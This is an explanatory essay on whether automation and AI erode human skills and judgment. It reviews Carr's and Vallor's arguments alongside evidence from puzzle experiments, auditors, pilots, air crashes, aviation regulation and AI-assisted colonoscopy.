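# Does automation erode the human skills needed to take control back? Carr, Vallor and the evidence

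## What do Carr and Vallor say people lose when machines do their work?

A driver in an unfamiliar city can work out a route from a paper map or follow spoken directions from a phone. Most people now use the phone because it is quicker and seldom gets them lost, but after a month they may still be unable to sketch the city. Handing a task or decision to a machine is *delegation*, whether or not the person still supervises the machine. People delegate arithmetic, spelling, the screening of job applicants and most of the work of flying an airliner, usually one task at a time.

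Delegating work to machines can leave people without a skill in two ways. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill a person once had because a machine now does the task, as when a taxi driver who knew the streets forgets them after ten years of satellite navigation. *Never-skilling* is failing to acquire the skill because a machine did the task from the start, as with a new driver who has always relied on satellite navigation. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to take a task back from a machine, because only the first driver has a skill to recover. The word "deskilling" comes from Harry Braverman's 1974 study of factory and office labour, *Labor and Monopoly Capital*.

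Braverman wrote about managers and machinists. Nicholas Carr, an American writer on technology, and Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, extend the worry to software. Carr is concerned with the loss of practical skill and knowledge, and Vallor with the loss of moral judgment.

### Carr's argument

Carr (2013) argues in *All Can Be Lost*, an essay for *The Atlantic*, that people whose work is taken over by software may move down instead of up, to entering data and watching for failures. *The Glass Cage* (2014) makes the case at greater length. Its title comes from the "glass cockpit", the pilots' name for a flight deck in which screens have replaced dials. Carr is opposing the view of the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who held that civilisation advances as people become able to do more important things without thinking about them. On this view, each task that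 goes to a machine frees someone for a higher one. Carr grants that history offers plenty of support for it, from the lever to the counting bead. But Whitehead was writing when machines took over narrow, repetitive jobs such as weaving and adding, and software now does work that requires observation, analysis and judgement.

Carr then attacks what scholars of automation call the *substitution myth*, the belief that a machine can replace one part of a job without changing the rest. For example, software that highlights suspicious areas on a mammogram changes the radiologist's task from searching an image to checking marks on it, and the radiologist may give the unmarked areas only a cursory look and miss an early tumour there.

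Since the late 1970s psychologists have documented a *generation effect*: people remember words much better when they call them to mind themselves than when they merely read them. Carr extends this to expertise in general. He argues that people who struggle with a task build up organised knowledge they can later draw on at once, and that software that removes the struggle also removes the learning. This is a large extrapolation from vocabulary tests, and research on teaching suggests that difficulty helps only up to a point. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes the trade-off instructors face: too much help may prevent lasting memories, but too little leaves learners floundering and wasting time. The useful amount of difficulty varies with the learner.

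Carr's last argument is economic. Designers know ways to keep people in practice. Software can hand control back at irregular intervals, leave the challenging parts of a task to the person, or make users repeat difficult work until they have learned it. But each method slows the work, and businesses want productivity while individuals want convenience. Few of them will choose the slower program to keep a skill they might need one day. The managers Braverman describes set out to make labour cheaper, but in Carr's account ordinary preferences are enough to cause the loss of skill without anyone intending it.

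Carr also describes *automation complacency* (checking a usually reliable machine too rarely), *automation bias* (following its wrong advice) and two air crashes in 2009. These are mainly failures of attention, trust and reaction at the controls, and people can be inattentive or misplace their trust without having lost any skill.

The case from Igloolik, an island in the Canadian Arctic, best fits the argument about skill. Inuit hunters there found their way across sea ice for about 4,000 years by reading winds, snowdrifts, stars and tides. Younger hunters have taken up satellite navigation, and the anthropologist Claudio Aporta, who had studied the hunters for more than fifteen years when Carr wrote, reported that way-finding had already deteriorated. An article published by NEPC, the National Education Policy Center in Colorado, describes a search for an overdue traveller in a blizzard.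 An elder noticed that the GPS was leading the party towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice, took over, and guided the others by the wind and the snowdrifts. The party could take control back from the device because one member still had the older knowledge. This evidence is field observation and anecdote, with no count of accidents before and after GPS, but it shows what Carr thinks is at stake more clearly than his statistics do.

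### The puzzle and the auditors

Carr relies on two studies to extend the generation effect from the laboratory to work with software. Both studies support him, but less firmly than he suggests.

In Carr's account, the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen had two groups solve a river-crossing puzzle on a computer, one with step-by-step guidance and one without. The guided group started faster, but the unguided group overtook it and, eight months later, finished almost twice as fast.

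*The Over-Assisting Interface* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2004) describes the experiment. Thirty people aged 19 to 28 moved five blue and five yellow balls between two boxes, using a dish that held three. Blue balls could not outnumber yellow ones in the dish or in either box unless no yellow ones were there. The program greyed out the buttons for illegal moves for fifteen people. The other fifteen could press any button but got an error message if the move was illegal. Neither version showed the solution, and both groups could look up the rules. Everyone solved the puzzle nine times from varying starting positions and then took a knowledge test. Eight months later, seven people from each group came back. They repeated the puzzle without being able to look up the rules, then tried a new version with missionaries and cannibals.

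| Measure | Illegal moves greyed out | No help |
|---|---|---|
| Knew the central rule | 9 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Judged puzzle positions correctly (out of 7) | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Eight months later: average seconds to first solution | 778 | 432 |
| Eight months later: new puzzles solved | 1.43 | 4.14 |

Van Nimwegen and colleagues had predicted that greying out would help at first, but they found no significant difference in time or steps. After about four rounds, nearly everyone was solving the puzzle in the minimum of eleven moves. There was some sign that people planned better without help. *Externalization vs. Internalization* (van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf, 2004), which covers the first session in more detail, reports that the unaided group reached dead ends 1.5 times on average in the last three rounds and the aided group 7.7 times. However, individuals varied so much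 that the overall difference fell just short of significance.

The retest is weaker evidence than "almost twice as quickly" implies. With seven people in each group and very uneven times, a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 70 seconds in favour of the helped group to about 760 seconds in favour of the unhelped group. The gap is statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. It also disappeared once people had solved the puzzle one time. Carr leaves out the stronger result, which came from a new puzzle. People who had learned without help solved almost three times as many problems in eight minutes as the helped group. In a parallel paper, *Can more help be worse?*, van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2004) call the work "a pilot study" with rather abstract material.

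Van Nimwegen, van Oostendorp and Tabachneck-Schijf (2005) followed this up in *The Role of Interface Style in Planning during Problem Solving*, giving 32 students similar puzzles and telling half of them to plan with care. Students with and without help from the interface were again equally fast and correct, and those without help again learned the rules better, scoring 1.95 out of 3 against 1.0. The instruction to plan reduced wasted moves among those without help and made no difference to those with it. This fits Carr's mechanism rather well, since it suggests that a helpful interface can stop people from planning even when they are trying to. Carr may also have drawn on later experiments from the same programme. In *The questionable impact of an assisting interface on performance in transfer situations*, van Nimwegen and van Oostendorp (2009) report that guided interfaces in those experiments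 could lead to worse performance.

These experiments bear on never-skilling, because the participants had no skill to lose at the start. They show that people can perform a task well with a machine's help without learning the rule that governs it, and that this deficit may stay hidden until the situation changes. Relearning was fast, but the puzzle was easy, and in an emergency the first attempt is the one that counts.

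The second study, *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008), compared professional auditors at three international accounting firms. According to Carr, two of the firms used software that proposed the business risks relevant to a client, while the third made its accountants pick them from a list. The researchers took the software away and asked the auditors to name the key risks in an industry they knew. This tested their *unaided performance*, or how well they did the task without the machine. Auditors who normally worked with less support listed more of the relevant risks.

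The study's strength is that it tested real auditors who had used the systems for a long time. But it compared auditors from only three firms, which may also differ in whom they hire, how they train staff and what clients they serve. Nobody assigned auditors to software at random or tested them before they began, so the study cannot show whether the result reflects deskilling, never-skilling or a difference that already existed. Dowling and colleagues call the study exploratory and describe an association. Carr writes that as the software becomes more capable, the accountants seem to become less so, but a single comparison cannot support that claim about change over time.

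Another experiment on accountants suggests that the effect on skill depends a good deal on how the software works. In *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, novices spent three days using an audit system on re-enacted client engagements. A redesigned interface and automatic explanations both helped them organise their knowledge more as experts do. Carr recommends designs of this kind, but he doubts whether firms will pay for them.

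### Is a lost skill a fair trade?

In *Nicholas Carr makes the case against automation*, The Verge's reviewer of *The Glass Cage* takes a view similar to Whitehead's. The reviewer accepts that pilots may be less skilled at flying by hand, but says flying is far safer. Because of Google Maps, the reviewer pays less attention to the streets but also explores more places without getting lost. The reviewer argues that every tool lets some skills lapse and fosters others, and thinks most of the losses Carr lists are either worth accepting for the benefits or fixable.

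Carr accepts the safety record but answers that no machine is infallible, so sooner or later someone will need the lost skill. That answer is more convincing for some skills than for others. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued in a 2025 essay that "de-skilling" is a catch-all for losses that may be harmful, trivial or even generative, and that the fear behind it is at least as old as Plato's *Phaedrus*. Few people would make much effort to relearn long division. The loss seems more serious when a person would need the skill to notice that the machine had gone wrong, or to carry on without it. For example, an auditor who can no longer think of the risks cannot tell that the software has left one out.

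It also matters who decides to give up the skill. Belshaw (2026), in *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, treats this as the main issue and reserves the word "unlearning" for cases where people choose to lose a skill they no longer value. The driver with the phone made that choice, but an auditor whose firm installs a new system probably did not, and a trainee who starts work after the system arrives cannot judge what the old practice was worth.

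### Vallor's argument

Vallor starts from Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation requires and act on it. People develop this moral skill through practice, as carpenters develop theirs, and cannot get it from rules. A nurse deciding how much to tell a frightened patient, or a teacher deciding whether to punish or let something pass, relies on having met many such cases, got some wrong and seen what followed. If machines take over these decisions, people lose the practice they need to develop the skill.

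Vallor uses *moral deskilling* to mean the weakening of moral judgment when people lose occasions to practise it. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) applied the idea to autonomous weapons, and a 2015 article extended it to new media and social robots, including those that might one day look after the old and the sick. She took the vocabulary from the argument over Braverman, where the effects of automation were mixed. It devalued the craft of machinists but also created new skills in engineering and in offices. Technology might likewise give people better moral practice than they had before, but Vallor complained in 2015 that neither markets nor culture were pushing in that direction.

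In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor also argues that AI systems that learn from data about people work like mirrors (Story, 2024, *Review of The AI Mirror by Shannon Vallor*). These systems, which include hiring and parole algorithms, content feeds and large language models, reflect the parts of human life that their training data happen to record. They can be useful, but Vallor thinks people who look to them for guidance about who they are and what to do next will tend to reproduce what they have already been. She thinks this would be catastrophic at a time when problems such as climate change call for moral improvisation.

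A hiring decision shows how the two halves of the argument fit together. Suppose a manager has two hundred applications for one post. Reading them is tedious, but it takes judgment. The manager has to decide whether a three-year gap on a CV should count against someone who was nursing a parent, and whether a rough covering letter is a sign of carelessness or of being the first in the family to go to university. The manager argues about such cases with colleagues, hires someone, and finds out over the next year whether the judgment was sound. Now suppose a program trained on the firm's past hires ranks the applications, and the manager interviews the top five. The hard cases are mostly further down the list, where nobody reads them, so the manager no longer gets practice at judging them. The ranking also carries forward the firm's earlier idea of a good employee, including whatever was unfair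 in it. If the firm wants to hire differently ten years later, its managers may have little experience of deciding what to look for instead.

Moral skill may also grow if the manager spends the hours saved on longer interviews, or uses the program to discover that the firm has been turning away carers for years. Vallor allows for this, and Story notes that she accepts uses of AI that expose injustices, connect people in need with those who can help them, or spread scientific knowledge.

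Vallor's argument also concerns confidence. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) objects that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human. People who come to see their judgment as a slower, less reliable version of the machine's have a reason to stop using their own judgment, however good it is. They might then not trust themselves to choose a different future, even if they were able to.

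### How much of this has anyone measured?

Vallor's claim about moral deskilling has very little evidence behind it. She put it forward in 2015 as a hypothesis and supported it with examples. She argued by analogy that because moral judgment is a skill, it should fade or fail to form without practice, as technical skill does. *TWCF Project Description*, a research proposal from the Australian National University, draws the same analogy but treats the conclusion as an open question. The puzzle and audit experiments lend some support to the premise that technical skill depends on practice. They don't show whether ranking software makes managers less fair, and it is hard to see what test of practical wisdom could settle that. Carr's claim about competence has some evidence of modest quality, while Vallor's is a philosophical argument with a plausible mechanism.

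Vallor's critics mostly dispute the mechanism. Story thinks she underrates people's ability to learn to stop misusing AI. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in the Cottingley fairies because he had seen photographs of them, but people later learned what a photograph can and cannot prove. Story argues that something similar will probably happen with chatbots, without any great moral re-education. This is a fair answer to the worry that people will mistake AI for a mind, but a weaker one to the worry that they will lose practice. Even if the manager in the example understands that the ranking reflects statistical patterns in past hires, relying on it will still mean losing practice.

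Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, accepts that ethical deskilling is a real possibility but thinks it is more likely to come from the way technology changes what institutions can do than from individuals failing to develop the right traits. In the hiring case, this would mean looking beyond the manager's character to whether anyone at the firm still has the time, the authority and the files to decide on applications without the program. A firm could lose all three even if every manager in it remained as wise as before.

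In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor holds that AI of the mirror kind is not on a direct path to general intelligence. This premise matters less than it may seem to. If systems can go well beyond the record of past human judgment, the fear that they will lock in the past becomes weaker. The argument about lost occasions would still hold, because a more inventive machine would give people even more reason to leave the choosing to it.

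### Where the two differ, and what Carr has added since

Carr worries mainly that people lose competence and engagement. He argues that the person at the screen knows less, notices less and gets less satisfaction from the work. Vallor worries that people lose self-government, the capacity to decide together what they ought to value and to change their minds about it. The two concerns overlap, and Carr ends his book with a moral duty to resist whatever would "enfeeble or enervate the soul". But protecting people's skills doesn't necessarily protect their self-government. A hospital might keep its surgeons in excellent practice and still let software decide which patients get surgery. Neither author wants people to give up the technology. Carr asks for tools that leave people challenging work, and Vallor asks for AI whose designers value restraint, restoration and care.

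Carr has since applied the generation effect to schools and generative AI in his newsletter essay "The Myth of Automated Learning", which Nielsen (2025) excerpts at length in *The Myth of Automated Learning*. Carr argues that a student's paper is only a proxy for the reading, weighing and arranging that went into it, and that a teacher could throw it away once it has a grade. He says AI lets students hand in the paper without doing that work, so a B student can now produce A work "while turning into a C student". This prediction can be tested, and at least one experiment has already found evidence against it. In a randomised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates who had used AI to study a new topic did better on unaided tests, including a week later.

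Carr comes closer to Vallor in other recent essays. In one, quoted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame*, he takes up the philosopher Günther Anders's idea that people have handed off so much design and production that they can no longer take pride in the results and feel inferior to their own products. This is very close to Vallor's point about confidence. In another, among the passages Nielsen has collected, Carr writes that when older generations die, the knowledge of what was lost when a technology arrived dies with them, and only the sense of what was gained remains. If he is right, never-skilling will be harder to notice than deskilling, because a hunter who grew up with GPS, unlike a pilot who is out of practice, can't remember having been more skilled.

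## Why do people who supervise machines miss failures and lose practice?

Engineers encountered the problem of out-of-practice supervisors in factories and power stations long before Carr wrote about pilots. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), and much of the later research tests some part of her argument.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers of automated plants tended to see the human operator as unreliable and to automate as much of the work as they could. The operator was left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, usually checking that the machine was working and taking over if it wasn't. (A *takeover* is the moment when a person must resume a task that a machine had been doing.) Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

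An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The experienced operator's sense of timing fades without use, so a veteran who has spent years watching a screen may handle the plant like a beginner. The veteran will also find it hard to tell whether a fault in the plant or a mistake in the last adjustment caused an odd reading. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual after their own skills have faded.

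Knowledge fades as well. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who has to act at once in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can monitor the display, but somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Even a perfectly alert supervisor couldn't check each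 decision, because the firm bought the computer to make decisions faster, and using more information, than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The people who supervised the first automated plants had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a worry that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. The first group risks losing its skills (deskilling), and the second risks never acquiring them (never-skilling). The difference matters to organisations because staff turnover replaces the first group with the second.

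She suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. A firm that automated to save money would understandably resist this expense.

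The paper is mostly argument, supported by scattered studies, some with mixed results. In one, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot when conditions outside were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

### Complacency and bias

Psychologists have since studied these failures of supervision as automation complacency and automation bias, the terms Carr uses. A pilot who stops checking the fuel gauges because the computer has always managed the fuel is complacent. Automation bias would lead a pilot to shut down a healthy engine because of a computer warning of fire, even though every other instrument looks normal. It also includes failing to act because the machine gave no warning, and in those cases it overlaps with complacency.

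Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both kinds of bias in a 1999 experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* People with a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it did not flag. They also followed its advice when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the best-known experiment on complacency. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions on a simple flight simulator. They steered by hand, managed the fuel, and supervised an automatic routine that was meant to catch system malfunctions. For some people the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for the others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.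 People whose routine had a constant success rate detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied. The gap appeared after about twenty minutes.

When Parasuraman and colleagues made monitoring the only task, people caught nearly every failure, however the automation behaved. They could see the failures but stopped looking when other work competed for their attention. The constant group also included people whose automation was consistently poor, which suggests that consistency can make people less vigilant even when the automation performs badly.

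Suppose a machine misses 120 of 1,000 faults. A supervisor who catches 33% of the misses finds about 40 and lets about 80 through. One who catches 82% finds about 98 and lets about 22 through. Either supervisor is better than none, but a firm that expected the first to catch nearly every miss would be badly wrong.

Real equipment fails far less often than the routine in this experiment, so researchers also tried sessions with a single failure. Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1996 that people were more likely to miss it when they had several tasks to do, and when it came late in the session.

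An earlier experiment had found almost no effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had forty students watch a simulated radar screen with sixteen aircraft for two hours. The hard part was spotting two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had a computer aid that pointed out such pairs but missed two of them, one early and one late. The researchers had warned them that it would miss a few. The aided students caught these two pairs 35 times out of a possible 40, and the unaided students caught them 36 times out of 40.

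The aided students took 28 seconds on average to respond to the first miss, against 14 for the unaided students. By the last miss the times were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. This contradicted what Thackray and Touchstone had predicted, but their students only had to watch the radar, and people who only had to monitor also did well in the 1993 experiment. The results suggest that complacency depends mostly on how people divide their attention. That is a problem in cockpits and control rooms, where supervisors nearly always have something else to do.

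### Is complacency a real thing?

Some researchers think the word "complacency" explains nothing. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used it as their main example of a "folk model", a common-sense label passed off as a scientific explanation. They objected that it replaces one large label with another instead of breaking the first into measurable parts, that no evidence could falsify it, and that people stretch it to situations it was never meant to cover. John Flach, quoted in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, had earlier joked about the circular reasoning, in which an investigator says the pilot lost track of the situation out of complacency, then infers the complacency from the fact that the pilot lost track.

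This criticism seems largely right about accident reports. It has less force against the 1993 experiment, which counted missed failures in groups doing the same work and so could show that one group missed more without guessing at anyone's state of mind. Other researchers answered the broader charge by citing many experiments on related ideas, such as trust in automation and mental workload, which they argued can be measured.

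Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more difficult objection in 2000. They argued that people can be called complacent only if they check less often than they should. Someone with three tasks who looks at a reliable gauge once a minute may be dividing their time sensibly and still miss a fault. The variable group's results show that people could have caught more faults, but not that the extra checking would have been worth the attention it took from steering and managing fuel. If the supervisors were behaving reasonably, telling them to be more vigilant won't help much, and the designer needs to change the job.

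### What sixteen pilots could still do

None of these experiments lasted long enough for anyone to lose a skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) is the study that bears most directly on lost practice. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, spent about five hours in a NASA simulator. They flew into Memphis, an airport most of them did not know, with various parts of the automation switched off. The copilot, who was in on the experiment, carried out instructions but offered no advice.

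All sixteen pilots said they had practised flying by hand on basic instruments early in their training, but only two still did so even sometimes. Their hand-eye skills had nonetheless held up fairly well. On the arrival, for instance, they missed 4 of 48 assigned speeds with full automation, 7 with the autopilot and its guidance display off, and 11 when they steered by hand but kept the guidance and automatic throttle. These differences were not statistically significant.

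Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally tracks the route, and none of them had been practising this. Fifteen of the sixteen could still tune the equipment, but four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no navigation errors. They mostly remembered how to work the equipment but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next.

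The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and secretly disabled the warnings that would have announced them.

| What the pilots did (out of 16) | Lagging altimeter | Wrong heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or neared a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |
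| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but they mainly had trouble working out what the fault was and acting in time. When the airspeed reading was false, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so thirteen times. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling faults in their airline's regular training did no better than the rest.

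Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the navigation computer on and 5% with it off. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = .56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The researchers suggest that these pilots have lost the habit of following the flight while the computer navigates, and their skills have faded as a result. But the same correlation could also appear if some pilots were simply less attentive that day. With sixteen pilots, the estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about .09 to .83.

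The study has bigger limits. It had only sixteen volunteers and no comparison group of pilots who had kept flying without automation. Nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so we don't know how well they once navigated by beacon. The word "retention" in the title therefore rests on the pilots' own accounts of their training. An older experiment that Casner and colleagues describe offers some support. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. That study did have a baseline, and it also found that hand-eye skill lasted while memory for procedures and the ability to keep track of them got significantly worse.

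Bainbridge seems to have been more right about knowledge than about manual skill. Casner and colleagues warn that hand-eye skill lasts only if people first learn it thoroughly. If basic training is cut, their reassuring result may no longer hold.

### Two crashes in 2009

Carr describes two accidents that seem to be clear cases of lost skill. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop flying on autopilot slowed too much while approaching Buffalo, New York. The stall warning went off, the autopilot disconnected, and the captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. Fifty people died. Four months later ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled. All 228 people on board died.

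The official investigations give a more complicated picture. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the Colgan captain's reaction as the probable cause and the crew's failure to monitor their airspeed as a contributing factor. But it also found that the captain had never built a good foundation in instrument flying, which would make his case closer to never-skilling than to deskilling. The French investigators, the BEA, noted that the Air France copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there, so they could not have forgotten that training.

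An accident cannot by itself prove that a skill has decayed, because it shows how a crew performed once, under stress, with no record of how the same people would have done ten years earlier. Surprise, tiredness and confusing displays can cause the same mistakes as lost skill. Investigators also look hardest at the flights that crash, and other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and landed safely. The crashes do show how little time pilots can have to take over. The Air France pilots had about four and a half minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the aircraft hitting the sea.

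### What regulators ask of pilots

In January 2013 the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sent airlines an alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which reported that an analysis of normal flights, incidents and accidents had found an increase in manual handling errors. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the alert warned that constant use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover quickly when an aircraft gets into trouble. It recommended switching off the autopilot when the workload is low, and the business aviation association NBAA (2013) noted that this included some cruise flight. Hand-flying in quiet conditions mostly exercises manual control, which Casner and colleagues later found had held up fairly well. It gives pilots less practice in navigation and diagnosis unless they also turn off the navigation aids. The FAA (2022)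 has since listed the Casner study as related guidance in another alert.

The main American guidance is now the FAA's circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), which covers monitoring and managing automated systems as well as hand-flying. Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, reports that the FAA drafted it because of persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews manage automation. The draft encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand on regular flights, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots*. The FAA still listed the circular as active in October 2025. The European regulator, EASA, revised its 2013 bulletin in June 2025 as *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025).

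All of these are recommendations, and the binding American rule is narrower. Since March 2019, airline pilots have had to train in a simulator for manually controlled slow flight, unreliable airspeed and recovery from a full stall. These are roughly the situations that the two crews failed to handle in 2009. This training helps with known emergencies, but Bainbridge's point about unforeseen faults still stands.

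### Why not take people out altogether?

Flying has become much safer while pilots have handed more of it over to automation, and EASA credits automation with a substantial part of the improvement. If people are also poor supervisors, there is a case for no longer relying on them, which Bainbridge accepts for some systems. She thinks a plant that can shut down cheaply and simply should do so automatically, though an aircraft in flight doesn't have that option. If a failure unfolds within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, only an automatic response will be fast enough. Where designers can't make a reliable one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks they shouldn't build the plant.

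Carr replies, correctly, that no machine is infallible, but he also needs to show that the person in reserve would do more good than harm. In the earlier calculation, the inattentive supervisor caught 40 of the 120 faults that the machine missed. If the same supervisor also overrode the machine in more than 40 of the 880 cases it had got right, and all mistakes were equally serious, the firm would be better off without a supervisor.

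The safety record can't settle this, because it comes from aircraft that have both automation and pilots. Investigators study crashes, but a problem that the crew fixes may leave hardly any trace. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that complex systems work largely because people adapt to what the designers didn't imagine. They describe anaesthetists' teams who had to set up a new monitoring screen again before every heart operation to make it usable. They also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the pilots had never heard of forced the nose down. The automation itself created the emergency and the pilots had no training for it, so lost skill and complacency don't explain those crashes.

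In the two 2009 accidents the autopilot had already disconnected, so replacing the pilots would have required a machine that could keep flying in conditions that made those autopilots disconnect. Designers may well build such machines, and for some tasks they already have. For the rest, people will tend to be left with the cases designers found hardest to automate, and they will be able to handle them only if somebody pays for the practice that the job no longer gives them.

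## Does working with AI weaken what people can do without it?

Unlike the pilot study, a good study of AI users would test how well people work without AI both before they start using it and after a period of use. It would also test similar people who never used AI.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines this formally. Its "skilling effect", λ, is how well people decide without an algorithm after repeatedly using one, minus how well they would have decided by then if they had never used it. A negative λ can mean that people lost skill (deskilling) or that they gained less than they would have otherwise (never-skilling), and telling which requires a test from before they used the algorithm. If a trainee's unaided score rises from 50 to 60 after using AI but would have risen to 70 without it, λ is −10 because the trainee learned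 less. If an expert's unaided score falls from 70 to 60 but would have stayed at 70 without AI, λ is also −10, but because the expert lost skill.

Surveys can't supply any of these numbers. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a US survey worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 students and found that those who trusted and routinely used AI reported less reflection and critical thinking. These answers show what people fear or believe about themselves, which may be a poor guide to what they can do. When Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates access to AI, the students' test scores rose but their ratings of their own knowledge did not.

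### Experienced doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence that professionals lose an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed ENDO-AID, an Olympus system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

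The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system arrived and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31% lower.

Comparing the doctors with themselves removes most differences between doctors, but the study had no centre without AI to show what would have happened anyway, and other things also changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that this workload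 might explain the result. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The researchers adjusted for both sex and age, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination, so the earlier and later patients may have differed in other ways.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises further published criticisms. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they do most of their searching. They also found no significant fall in adenomas per examination or in the detection of advanced adenomas, which critics find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This last criticism is weaker than it sounds, because the number of adenomas per examination did fall by about a fifth, just short of significance, and advanced adenomas were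 so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

The detection rate with AI on was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier. This is harder for the deskilling account to explain. Budzyń and colleagues think the later unaided rate was artificially low, and suggest that the same effect may have made AI look better than it was in earlier trials. But if the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, doctors using AI should have done at least as well as before. Perhaps the new patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors were more rushed. The three-point gap could also be chance.

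Even if AI did cause the fall, I would not assume that the doctors had forgotten anything.

The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is very short compared with the decade some accountants had used their software before losing it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. If a doctor searches less carefully because a machine usually helps, the problem is closer to complacency than to lost skill, even when the machine is off.

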